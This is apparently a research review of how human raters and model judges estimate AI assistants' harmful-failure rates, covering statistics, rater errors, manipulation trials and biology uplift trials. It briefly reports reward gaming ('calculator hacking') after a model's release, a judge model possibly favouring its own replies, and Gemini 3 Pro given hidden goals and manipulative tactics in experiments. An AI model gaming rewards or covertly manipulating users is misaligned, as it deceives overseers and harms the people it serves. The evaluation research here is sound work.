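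In medicine, good advice may not change what people decide. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, showed 600 people without medical training a real patient's description of symptoms. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and treating the problem at home. They then read advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, an app designed to assess symptoms, and chose again. Ada raised the share of correct decisions from 53.2% to 64.5%. With ChatGPT, the share was effectively unchanged (54.8% before and 54.2% after).

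Poor questions from the participants can't explain this result, because the researchers wrote ChatGPT's prompt and saved its answer in advance. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review, found that language models alone made the right choice in 58–76% of cases, and lay people in 47–62%. From those figures alone, one might expect ChatGPT to help at least a little. The trial took place in March 2024, so current models may do better, but a developer would have to test them with people to know.

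In live conversations, people may leave out information that the assistant needs. Someone with an unexplained rash may not know that a new medicine is relevant, whereas a simulated user with the whole case in its instructions may mention it in the first message. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google studied 163 people who asked about their own health. They built a version of Gemini that asked for details before settling on an answer. In the largest of their four studies, 130 people tried both this version and ordinary Gemini, and rated this version as more helpful and better tailored to them. These ratings don't show that its medical advice was safer.

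### Model judges

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether assistants leave users in control, for example by asking clarifying questions or declining to make major decisions for them. OpenAI's o3 scored the replies by deducting points for listed faults. For comparison, 468 Prolific workers assessed 900 of the replies, about five workers per reply.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.583 between the model judge and the workers' average score, but only 0.320 between individual workers and the average of the other workers. The judge therefore predicted the group's average score better than a typical worker did.

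That would be possible even if the group were wrong. Suppose worker *i* gives a reply the score

$$x_i = S + e_i$$

where *S* is the view that all the workers share and *e* is that worker's own quirks and carelessness. Averaging the scores of *n* workers cancels much of *e* but none of *S*. If a judge's score is exactly *S*, its correlation with the workers' average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}}$$

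where the σ² terms are the variances of the two parts. If *e* varies twice as much as *S* and there are five workers, the judge's correlation is 0.85. By the same reasoning, another worker's correlation with that average would be 0.49.

The calculation is the same whether *S* is right or wrong. If the workers all tend to believe confident replies, that tendency is part of *S*, and a judge with the same weakness will agree with them more closely than one without it.

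Sturgeon and colleagues don't treat the workers' ratings as ground truth either. When they inspected disagreements between the workers and the judge, they tended to side with the judge. This is some evidence that the judge was right, but the researchers had also written its rules. Some of those rules are debatable, such as deducting points when an assistant agrees to be a user's companion, so the judge could follow them perfectly and still score a response wrongly.

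Repeating a model judge's ratings doesn't remove its disagreement with experts. In the suicide-risk study by Bentley and colleagues, GPT-4o rated the same 90 conversations five times. Its agreement with itself was 0.98, but its agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81. Four model judges caught between 77% and 85% of the cases that the clinicians had rated as having high potential for harm.

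A model judge may agree with experts less about some assistants than about others. GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians was 0.92 when it judged its own conversations, but 0.71 when it judged Gemini 3's. GPT-4o may have favoured its own replies. Its replies may also have been easier to rate, since the clinicians agreed with each other more about GPT-4o than about the other assistants, and longer, more complex replies had been harder to rate consistently in practice rounds. Some of the difference may also be chance, because there were only 30 conversations per assistant.

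*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) reports that model judges broadly followed human ratings of mental health conversations but gave systematically higher scores. Such a judge could rank assistants correctly and still make all of them look safer than they are. The bias can also depend on the question. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate their customer service conversations, it rated the agent as much more human-like than the participants did, but judged task completion slightly more strictly.

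A simple automatic check isn't necessarily better than participants' ratings. τ-bench counts a task as successful if the company's database ends up in the expected state. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. The check can reject a valid solution that its designers didn't expect, while a customer can't see whether the agent recorded a refund. When the check and the participant disagree, someone should investigate the conversation to find out which is right.

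### People who read the transcript

Third-party raters can judge conversations they would never have started themselves, but they disagree a great deal. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from 117 of the 124 Prolific workers recruited. About five workers read each of 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and rated the recommender on 18 qualities.

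The reliability of a single rating was 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction, and 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed. All the recommenders were in fact human. If one rating has reliability *r*, the average of *k* ratings has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With about five raters per conversation, reliability is 0.69 for accuracy and 0.41 for humanness. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, a study would need 7 raters per conversation for accuracy and 22 for humanness.

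The study also found a halo effect, which more raters wouldn't fix. Ratings of satisfaction, trust, accuracy and several other qualities rose and fell together, as if readers had formed one overall impression and applied it to most of the questions. General impressions similarly affected the factuality ratings in the study by Hosking and colleagues.

Readers' judgements also depend on how much of the conversation they see. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) had Mechanical Turk workers judge one reply from each of 40 film conversations in the same collection. Some workers saw only the current exchange, while others also saw part or all of the earlier conversation. The table gives the workers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa.

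| Earlier conversation shown | Agreement on relevance | Agreement on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Workers who saw none of the earlier conversation rated more replies as relevant and useful, apparently because they had no evidence against them. In a safety study, this would hide failures. For example, "Take as many as you like" is dangerous if the user asked about sleeping pills, but a worker who sees only the reply could assume the question was about something harmless, like paper napkins.

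Workers who saw the full conversation may have agreed less on usefulness because they had more information to disagree about, so lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean their judgements were worse. Summaries written by GPT-4 improved agreement among workers who would otherwise have seen none of the earlier conversation, and took less time than reading it in full. For safety ratings, though, a summary that left out an important detail, such as a mention of sleeping pills, would be worse than no summary.

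### When experts disagree

Clinicians are the obvious judges of medical or mental health advice. In the DICES conversations, a large crowd rated many replies safe that Google's safety experts rated unsafe. But each conversation has only one expert label, so the data can't be used to measure how often experts would disagree with each other.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists used the same instructions to rate 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages on eight aspects of safety and quality. Their reliability, measured by intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum acceptable value of 0.40. They agreed least about suicide and self-harm and most about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

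Some psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they explained their ratings by different views of good care: one put safety first, another stressed keeping the person engaged, and a third gave more weight to culture. Carelessness was therefore not the main cause of their disagreement. Averaging can hide this kind of disagreement. If one psychiatrist gives 5 to a reply that immediately refers the user to a crisis line, and another gives it 1 for ending the conversation, the average is 3, the same as for a reply that both considered mediocre.

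The clinicians in the study by Bentley and colleagues agreed much more closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77. The two statistics aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large. They used a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the assistant had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. They trained together, received feedback between batches, and read whole conversations instead of single replies. They also all worked for Spring Health, the mental health company behind the test.

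Experts probably find it easier to agree on whether an assistant did a particular thing than on whether its reply was good. Shared training may also have taught them one company's standard, much as the pairs of researchers in Lee and colleagues' study developed their own rules for rating chatbots. Even with this training, the clinicians' most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". A developer that reports how often its assistant mishandles suicidal users should therefore say whose standard it applied.

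Neither study included crowdworkers, so neither shows how many of the same failures a crowd would have caught. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes a compromise for conversations with users who show signs of psychosis. Psychologists and psychiatrists helped write the criteria, and non-specialists applied them. These raters agreed well with each other, and the researchers used their consensus to test model judges. The study didn't test whether psychiatrists would have given the same ratings. This approach seems reasonable for faults that anyone can see once they know what to look for, such as a missing crisis number. It would work less well for a wrong dose, unless the criteria included the correct dose.

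## How errors change an estimated failure rate

The hypothetical developer described earlier paid for 1,000 crowd sessions, received no reports of harmful advice, and announced that fewer than 1 in 200 conversations with its assistant contain such advice. Missed harms, inattentive participants and repeated sessions all weaken that claim, by amounts we can calculate with simple arithmetic.

### The bound from a clean result

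If each session independently has a probability *p* of containing harmful advice, the probability that *n* sessions contain none is (1 − *p*)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean result becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

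$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 1,000 sessions, the bound is 0.3%, or about 1 in 333. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The bound is below the developer's figure of 1 in 200, or 0.5%, so the claim seems to hold with a margin.

Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it to 1975 in the medical literature and notes that it also works for subgroups. If only 50 of the 1,000 participants are over 55, a clean result gives an upper bound of 6% for that group.

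The 3 in the formula comes from choosing 95% confidence. At 99% it becomes 4.6, which gives 0.46% and still supports the claim. At 99.9% it becomes 6.9, which gives 0.69%, too high to support the claim.

When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. The 3/*n* rule uses only the number of patients.

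### Adding the errors one at a time

The inputs in this example are illustrative. The first is sensitivity, the share of truly harmful sessions that raters flag. If it is 40%, a session produces a report with probability 0.4*p* instead of *p*, and the same derivation gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{0.4\,n}$$

For 1,000 sessions, that is 0.75%, so the claim no longer holds after the first correction. It would have held only if raters caught at least 60% of harmful sessions.

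Assuming a sensitivity of 40% isn't especially pessimistic. Readers in Wen and colleagues' study rejected between 30% and 59% of the wrong answers. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study caught at most about 9% of the errors in assertive replies, judging by the researchers' own marks. At a sensitivity of 9%, the bound would be 3.3%.

Suppose that 10% of the sessions had no attentive human, because the participant was clicking through or had left the work to an AI agent. If those sessions could never produce a report, only 900 count, and the bound rises to 3/(0.4 × 900), or 0.83%. This adjustment is valid only if the 40% was measured among attentive participants. If researchers measured it across all participants, it already accounts for the inattentive ones, and removing their sessions would count the same error twice.

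Finally, suppose the 1,000 sessions came from 200 people who did five each. Someone who asks about medication once may well ask again, and someone who misses one wrong dose will probably miss the next. Statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect. For *m* sessions per person and a correlation of ρ between the reports from any two of them, it is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

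With five sessions and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2, or 1.8. The 900 sessions are then equivalent to about 500 independent ones, and the bound is 3/(0.4 × 500), or 1.5%.

| Assumption added | Calculation | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sessions, every harm reported | 3 / 1,000 | 0.30% |
| Raters catch 40% of harmful sessions | 3 / (0.4 × 1,000) | 0.75% |
| 10% of sessions had no attentive human | 3 / (0.4 × 900) | 0.83% |
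| Each person did five sessions | 3 / (0.4 × 500) | 1.5% |

The last step is an approximation. The design effect measures how much repeated participation increases the variance of an average, but the probability of getting no reports at all also depends on how failures are spread across people, which a single correlation doesn't determine. In a common model, each person's failure rate comes from a beta distribution, and the same correlation then gives a bound of about 1.2%. The 1.5% bound is therefore somewhat cautious, but both bounds are more than twice the figure the developer announced.

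The correlation also has to come from another study, because a study with no reports contains no information about whether reports cluster. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for analysing model evaluations, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) as finding that allowing for such clustering can more than triple the standard error. The design effect is a ratio of variances, so tripling the standard error means a design effect of nine.

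Under the assumptions in the table, the developer would need 3,000 clean sessions to support its original claim if each person still completed five, or about 1,670 if each person completed one.

The sensitivity is also uncertain. If researchers planted 50 replies they knew were unsafe and raters noticed 20 of them, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 28% to 54%. At 28%, the final bound would be 2.1% instead of 1.5%.

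### When no reports means almost nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an ordering assistant that a company built for a Singapore coffee brand. The company's automatic quality gate, which decides whether a conversation counts as a failure, flagged none of 100 test conversations. By the 3/*n* rule, the failure rate should have been below 3%, but human reviewers of the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as mistakes about what was in the customer's basket.

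In a later count of 220 conversations, a model judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but its scoring form covered only the customer's intention, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation. It filed nearly all the notes about baskets and order confirmations under tone of voice. The gate didn't use those scores, since it failed a conversation only when the software crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A crowd study could go wrong in the same way if participants described a dangerous answer in the comment box and the researchers counted only the ticks next to "harmful".

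Zhang and colleagues conclude that, without independent human data, a failure rate of zero from such a gate can't put an upper bound on the true rate. This is correct when the sensitivity is unknown. The developer in the running example gets a bound of 0.75% only by assuming that raters catch 40% of the harm. If raters caught none of a particular kind of harm, the developer would have no bound for that kind, however many sessions it ran.

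### False alarms

So far, the example has had no false alarms, although real participants sometimes report harm that didn't happen. Specificity is the share of harmless sessions that raters leave unflagged. If sensitivity is *s* and specificity is *c*, the share of sessions that raters flag is

$$o = s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)$$

The first term is the harm they catch and the second is the false alarms. Solving for *p* gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

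$$p = \frac{o + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

For example, suppose raters flag 5% of sessions as harmful, with a sensitivity of 0.4 and a specificity of 0.97. The corrected failure rate is 0.02/0.37, or about 5.4%. Of 1,000 sessions, about 54 would be harmful. Raters would miss about 32 of these, and about 28 of the 50 sessions they flagged would be harmless. The corrected rate is close to the raw 5% only because these two large errors nearly cancel.

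The corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. With the same 5%, a specificity of 0.96 would imply a true rate of 2.8%, and 0.98 would imply 7.9%. At 0.95, every report would be a false alarm.

The problem gets worse as failures become rarer. With the same raters, a harmless assistant would receive about 30 reports in 1,000 sessions. An assistant that failed in 0.5% of sessions would receive about 32, two of them real. Chance typically moves the count by five or six, so 1,000 sessions are too few to distinguish the two assistants. If only 28 reports came in, the formula would give a failure rate of −0.5%.

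Researchers often replace a corrected rate with zero if it comes out negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this with GPT-5.4's judgements of whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The model correctly classified 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 0.968, so any observed similarity rate below 3.2% became zero. With only 94 pairs, that threshold is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. The study's confidence intervals account for this uncertainty, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a general way to do so.

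Setting negative estimates to zero also creates a bias. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) tested the formula in 10,000 simulated antibody surveys for each set of conditions. When at most 5% of people had antibodies and specificity was 95% or lower, the estimates were too high on average, because negative estimates were raised to zero while overestimates were left unchanged. An individual survey could still produce an estimate of zero by chance.

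*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest deals with false alarms when it estimates how often users see prohibited content. If 0.1% of views are violations and the labelling model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the views it flags are not violations. Pinterest therefore concentrates on reducing false alarms. When the measured rate jumps, specialists check the cases that most affect the estimate before the company accepts the rise as real.

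A crowd study can easily do the same, because a competent reader can check 32 flagged transcripts in a day or two. If the reader confirms two failures, dividing their rate by a sensitivity of 0.4 gives an estimated failure rate of 0.5%. With so few failures, the 95% interval is wide, from 0.06% to 1.8%.

### Why comparisons behave differently

A developer may only want to know whether a new version is safer than the old one. If raters make errors at the same rates with both versions, the formula for *o* implies that the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by *s* + *c* − 1, a quantity called Youden's J, which is 0.37 in the example. Suppose the new version fails in 2% of sessions and the old one in 4%. Raters would flag about 3.7% and 4.5%, so the gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 0.74. A study large enough to detect this smaller gap would still show that the new version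 is safer.

Raters' errors can reverse a comparison between two versions of an assistant if raters miss more failures in one version than in the other. Suppose the old version fails in 4% of sessions and the new one in 2%, but raters catch only 15% of the old version's failures, because it writes more confidently, and 40% of the new version's. Ignoring false alarms, they would flag 0.6% of the old version's sessions and 0.8% of the new version's. The old version would look safer even though it fails twice as often, and a larger sample would make this wrong result look more certain.

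Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. He compared two small models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. When another model, Mistral Large, judged the answers, Gemma appeared 12.7 points less accurate, because the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers (its J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen).

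Correcting both models with the same sensitivity and specificity made the estimate worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind. The formula divides by J, so a small J magnifies any remaining error. With separate figures for each model, the estimate was no longer confidently wrong, but its interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, which starts from human-labelled answers and uses the judge only to refine the estimate, correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was about three times the true gap.

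The judges in this test were models marking exam questions, and nobody has run the same test with crowdworkers and safety ratings. But the results of Hosking and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers' errors also depend on style. A developer comparing two assistants should therefore measure sensitivity and specificity separately for each, even if the same people rated both.

### Claims of 1 in 10,000

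To support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 sessions, the 3/*n* rule requires 30,000 sessions with no reported failures. That is more than HUMAINE's 23,404 participants, and it assumes that raters miss nothing. If raters catch 40% of harm and a tenth of sessions have no attentive human, the study needs about 83,000 people with one session each. At HUMAINE's rate of about £2.25 per session, their pay alone would cost almost £190,000. With five sessions per person and the earlier correlation, the study would need 150,000 sessions.

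A safe assistant could also fail this test by bad luck. If its true failure rate were 1 in 20,000, half the claimed maximum, the chance of no failures in 30,000 perfectly rated sessions would be 22%. A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer would need 47,000 sessions to support the same claim.

Measuring a low failure rate takes many more sessions than showing that it is below some limit. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 10% of that rate takes about 10 million samples. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, the same calculation gives about a million.

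One way to learn more from each conversation is to give the assistant the same message many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times. The single answers used a setting that always picks the most likely next word, which may explain a little of the difference. A crowdworker who gets a safe reply has seen only one of the replies the assistant might have given, and a developer can cheaply generate thousands more from the same message.

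In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of test messages to predict failures in a much larger set. They estimate how likely each test message is to produce the behaviour, then extend the trend among the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest probability in the larger set. When they used 900 messages to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such a forecast could warn a developer of a coming problem, but a tenfold error could turn a true rate of 1 in 100,000 into an estimate of 1 in 10,000.

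*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a newer method. It uses the changes that safety training made to a model's word probabilities to make the model fail more often, measures the higher failure rate, and extrapolates back to the normal model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, and the method worked for rates down to about 1 in 100,000 with around 1,000 labelled outputs and a larger unlabelled scan. It requires access to the word probabilities, which crowd researchers outside the company that makes the model rarely have. Someone must also recognise the failures, so low sensitivity remains a problem.

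### Missing conditions

A larger sample can't make up for leaving out a whole type of conversation. Suppose 10% of an assistant's conversations are spoken and a study includes only typed ones. A million typed sessions without a failure would put the failure rate for typing below 0.0003%, but the overall rate could still be as high as 10% if every spoken conversation failed. The same reasoning applies to a missing group of users.

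The gap matters most when failures concentrate in a few conditions. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. In a problem about juggling balls, about 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A test that left out that fraction would have found a failure rate about a fifth as high, no matter how many other versions it used. These were small models doing arithmetic, and harmful advice may be less concentrated. But an assistant that handles most medicines well and gets one drug interaction wrong would produce the same pattern.

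Sampling from real use covers many conditions that a test might otherwise miss. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers later compared the predicted rates with the rates after release, using about 1.3 million conversations in total. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, though, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, partly because many rates had barely changed.

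The method still left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data. It also tested only one new reply at a time, so it couldn't show how a user would react to that reply.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in the predicted rate of "calculator hacking", OpenAI's name for a way of gaming the reward used in training. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay and the real product, such as how the model's tools behaved. More conversations would have made the prediction more precise without bringing it closer to the actual rate.

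## Study designs that could support a safety claim

A larger study helps only once the developer has decided which conversations its claim is about. The hypothetical developer worked backwards: it ran 1,000 crowd sessions and then wrote a sentence that the result seemed to support. It would do better to write the sentence first, for example:

> In the three months after version 4 of the assistant is released, when adults in Britain type questions to it about stopping or changing a prescribed medicine, fewer than 1 in 200 sessions will contain advice that pharmacists judge likely to cause injury.

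Most of the study design follows from the wording of the claim. Pharmacists define the harm, so they have to read the transcripts. The users take prescribed medicines, so the developer should recruit people who do, perhaps through pharmacies, and let them ask their own questions. The developer must keep version 4 unchanged during the study and continue sampling conversations for three months after release.

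The number of sessions needed depends on the maximum failure rate in the claim and on the share of failures that evaluators catch. If pharmacists catch 90% of the dangerous advice, about 670 sessions with no failures found are enough, compared with 1,500 if the developer relies on participants who catch 40%. But a study that allows no failures can easily reject an assistant that meets the claim. An assistant that fails in 1 of 1,000 sessions is well within the claimed limit, yet pharmacists would have a 45% chance of finding at least one failure in 670 sessions. With 1,400 sessions, the developer could find up to two failures and still support the claim, and the same assistant would pass about 87% of the time.

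### Components and their costs

| Component | Problem it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting the users named in the claim | A panel that leaves out the people most at risk | Slower recruitment through clinics, patient groups or the product itself |
| Verified participants | AI agents and duplicate accounts | Genuine people wrongly excluded, and identity data to protect |
| Planted failures | Not knowing how much harm raters miss | Writing realistic failures and explaining them to participants afterwards |
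| Random assignment to another assistant or to none | Mistaking differences between people for effects of the assistant | A second group of similar size |
| Recorded behaviour and outcomes | Harms that participants enjoy or don't notice | Longer sessions and follow-up |
| Expert reading of transcripts | Faults that lay people miss, such as wrong doses | Experts' time |
| Repeated sessions over weeks | Harms that develop slowly, such as dependence | Much more pay, and people who drop out |
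| Preregistration | Choosing the most flattering study, outcome or exclusion rule | Some preparation and less freedom to change plans |
| Independent analysis | Mistakes and convenient choices by the developer | Sharing sensitive data with outsiders |
| Monitoring after release | Users and uses that the study didn't include | Permanent staff and access to private conversations |

Having experts read the transcripts can save money. In the earlier example of an update that cut the failure rate from 4% to 2%, participants' errors shrank the measured gap to 0.74 percentage points. Detecting that gap 80% of the time would take about 11,300 sessions per version, which would cost £51,000 in pay for both versions at HUMAINE's £2.25 per session. If pharmacists read every transcript and made no mistakes, about 1,140 sessions per version would be enough. At ten minutes per transcript and an assumed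 £60 an hour, the reading and the participants' pay together would cost about £28,000. Real pharmacists make mistakes and disagree, so the saving would be smaller.

### Planted failures

Researchers can measure sensitivity, the share of failures that raters catch, by planting known failures in the responses. The study by Hosking and colleagues used misplaced replies in a similar way, but raters who notice such obvious errors may still miss a wrong drug dose.

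To test whether raters notice dangerous advice, a pharmacist could take the assistant's real replies about medicines and change one thing in each, such as doubling a dose or removing a warning, while keeping the tone and length the same. A second pharmacist would confirm that each altered reply is dangerous and the original is not. Raters would read a mix of altered and original conversations without knowing how many had been altered. Their sensitivity would be the share of altered conversations they judged dangerous, and their specificity would be the share of originals they judged safe.

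If the true sensitivity is about 40%, estimating it to within five percentage points takes roughly 370 ratings of planted failures, spread over many raters and many different failures. Estimating it to within ten points takes about 90. The failures should be fairly rare, because raters who see one in every third conversation will start looking for them. If 1 conversation in 20 contains a planted failure, getting 370 ratings of failures takes 7,400 ratings in total.

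The mix of planted failures matters as much as the number. Suppose raters notice 90% of insults and 10% of wrong doses. A study that plants equal numbers of each will report a sensitivity of 50%. If nine out of ten real failures are wrong doses, the true sensitivity is 18%. A developer using the 50% figure would estimate 20 harmful sessions from ten confirmed reports, when the actual number would be about 56. Reporting sensitivity separately for each kind of harm is safer. The study also can't measure how well raters notice a kind of harm that nobody thought to plant.

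People who read transcripts may notice different things from people in the middle of a conversation, so an interactive evaluation also needs planted failures in live sessions. Researchers can plant them safely by using invented facts. For example, they could give participants a leaflet for a fictional medicine that limits adults to two tablets a day, and later have the assistant recommend four. Participants couldn't follow the advice because the medicine doesn't exist, and the researchers would explain the error at the end. Since participants have the correct limit in front of them, the result probably overstates how often they would notice a wrong dose of a real medicine.

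### Trials of manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, combined several of these components. It included nine experiments with 10,101 crowdworkers in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The study defined manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, for example through false urgency, instead of giving facts and evidence.

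Each participant considered a public policy, an investment or a choice between two food supplements, and gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned about a third to read cards that favoured one side. The others talked for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of changing their minds. The researchers instructed it to use manipulative tactics with half of these participants. With the rest, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive.

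Participants then gave their opinion again and made decisions that seemed to have real consequences. They could sign a petition, ask to see an adviser, or give up part of a bonus to support a charity, invest in a fund or try a supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were invented. The table compares the AI conversations with the cards.

| Subject | Opinions | Petition or adviser | Money |
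|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | AI changed more | AI obtained more signatures | No significant difference |
| Investment | AI changed more | No significant difference | AI led more people to invest |
| Supplements | Mixed | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Changing someone's opinion therefore didn't always change what they did. A higher rate of manipulative replies also didn't reliably make the model more persuasive. In the policy experiments, a model judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for them and in 8.8% when they did not, yet the two versions were about equally persuasive. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change of opinion. Counting manipulative replies doesn't measure their effect, but a developer who measures only the effect will miss failed attempts at manipulation.

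The result also depends on the comparison group. AI had the least effect on supplement choices, perhaps partly because the comparison group's cards on supplements were unusually persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes four persuasion experiments in which the comparison group instead talked with an AI about a neutral topic. That design separates the effect of the arguments from the effect of chatting with an AI. Cards are the better comparison for measuring what AI adds to material that people would have read anyway.

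Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasion" because honest arguments can also change minds. They acknowledge that an online experiment is removed from real life and that their participants suffered no real harm. In Google DeepMind's summary of the work, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) adds that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict what happens outside it. The experiments support a claim about what Gemini 3 Pro can do when someone gives it a hidden goal. They can't show how often it manipulates people in normal use, because every AI conversation included such a goal.

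### Trials of help with dangerous tasks

Trials of dangerous abilities usually measure uplift, the improvement in people's performance when they have access to AI. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues for measuring uplift because a model may produce dangerous text that gives people little practical help.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI models help novices with biology tasks in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models without their usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that represented parts of a process for making viruses.

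In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. People with AI did get further in most individual steps. In a combined analysis, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though this estimate is uncertain (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

The trial's organisation is a good model for safety studies. The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began. An independent statistician randomised the participants, and the staff who judged the work didn't know which group had produced it. The researchers later lowered one threshold for success, but before they learned who had been in which group, so they couldn't choose the change to favour a particular result. They also blocked AI tools on the internet group's devices and network. Four of the 76 people in that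 group still reported occasional help from AI, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result therefore doesn't prove that AI didn't help, though a developer could easily misread it that way. A standard calculation from the two actual rates is consistent with AI raising the completion rate by up to about 7 percentage points. The trial would support a developer's safety claim if the developer had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 10 points, but not if the limit was 5.

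Researchers testing a safety claim have reason to set the largest acceptable increase in harm in advance instead of looking for a "significant" difference. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of p = 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. A strict threshold reduces the risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist. But it also makes real harm harder to detect, which benefits a developer who hopes to find none, so the rule can make a false claim of safety more likely.

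The kind of task also matters. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier trials, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes the trial with the largest effect in this table.

| Trial | Participants | Type of task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | Questions, with web access | At most a mild improvement, not significant |
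| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Physical laboratory | No evidence of improvement |
| *In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 novices | Computer-based tests | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Physical laboratory | No significant improvement in the main outcome |

The models also differed, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the task. Still, the study by Hong and colleagues and the computer-based trial used models from the same period, and the fourfold improvement in novices' test answers wasn't matched by a similar improvement in laboratory work. A developer making a claim about what people can do should therefore measure their performance on the practical task as well as their test answers.

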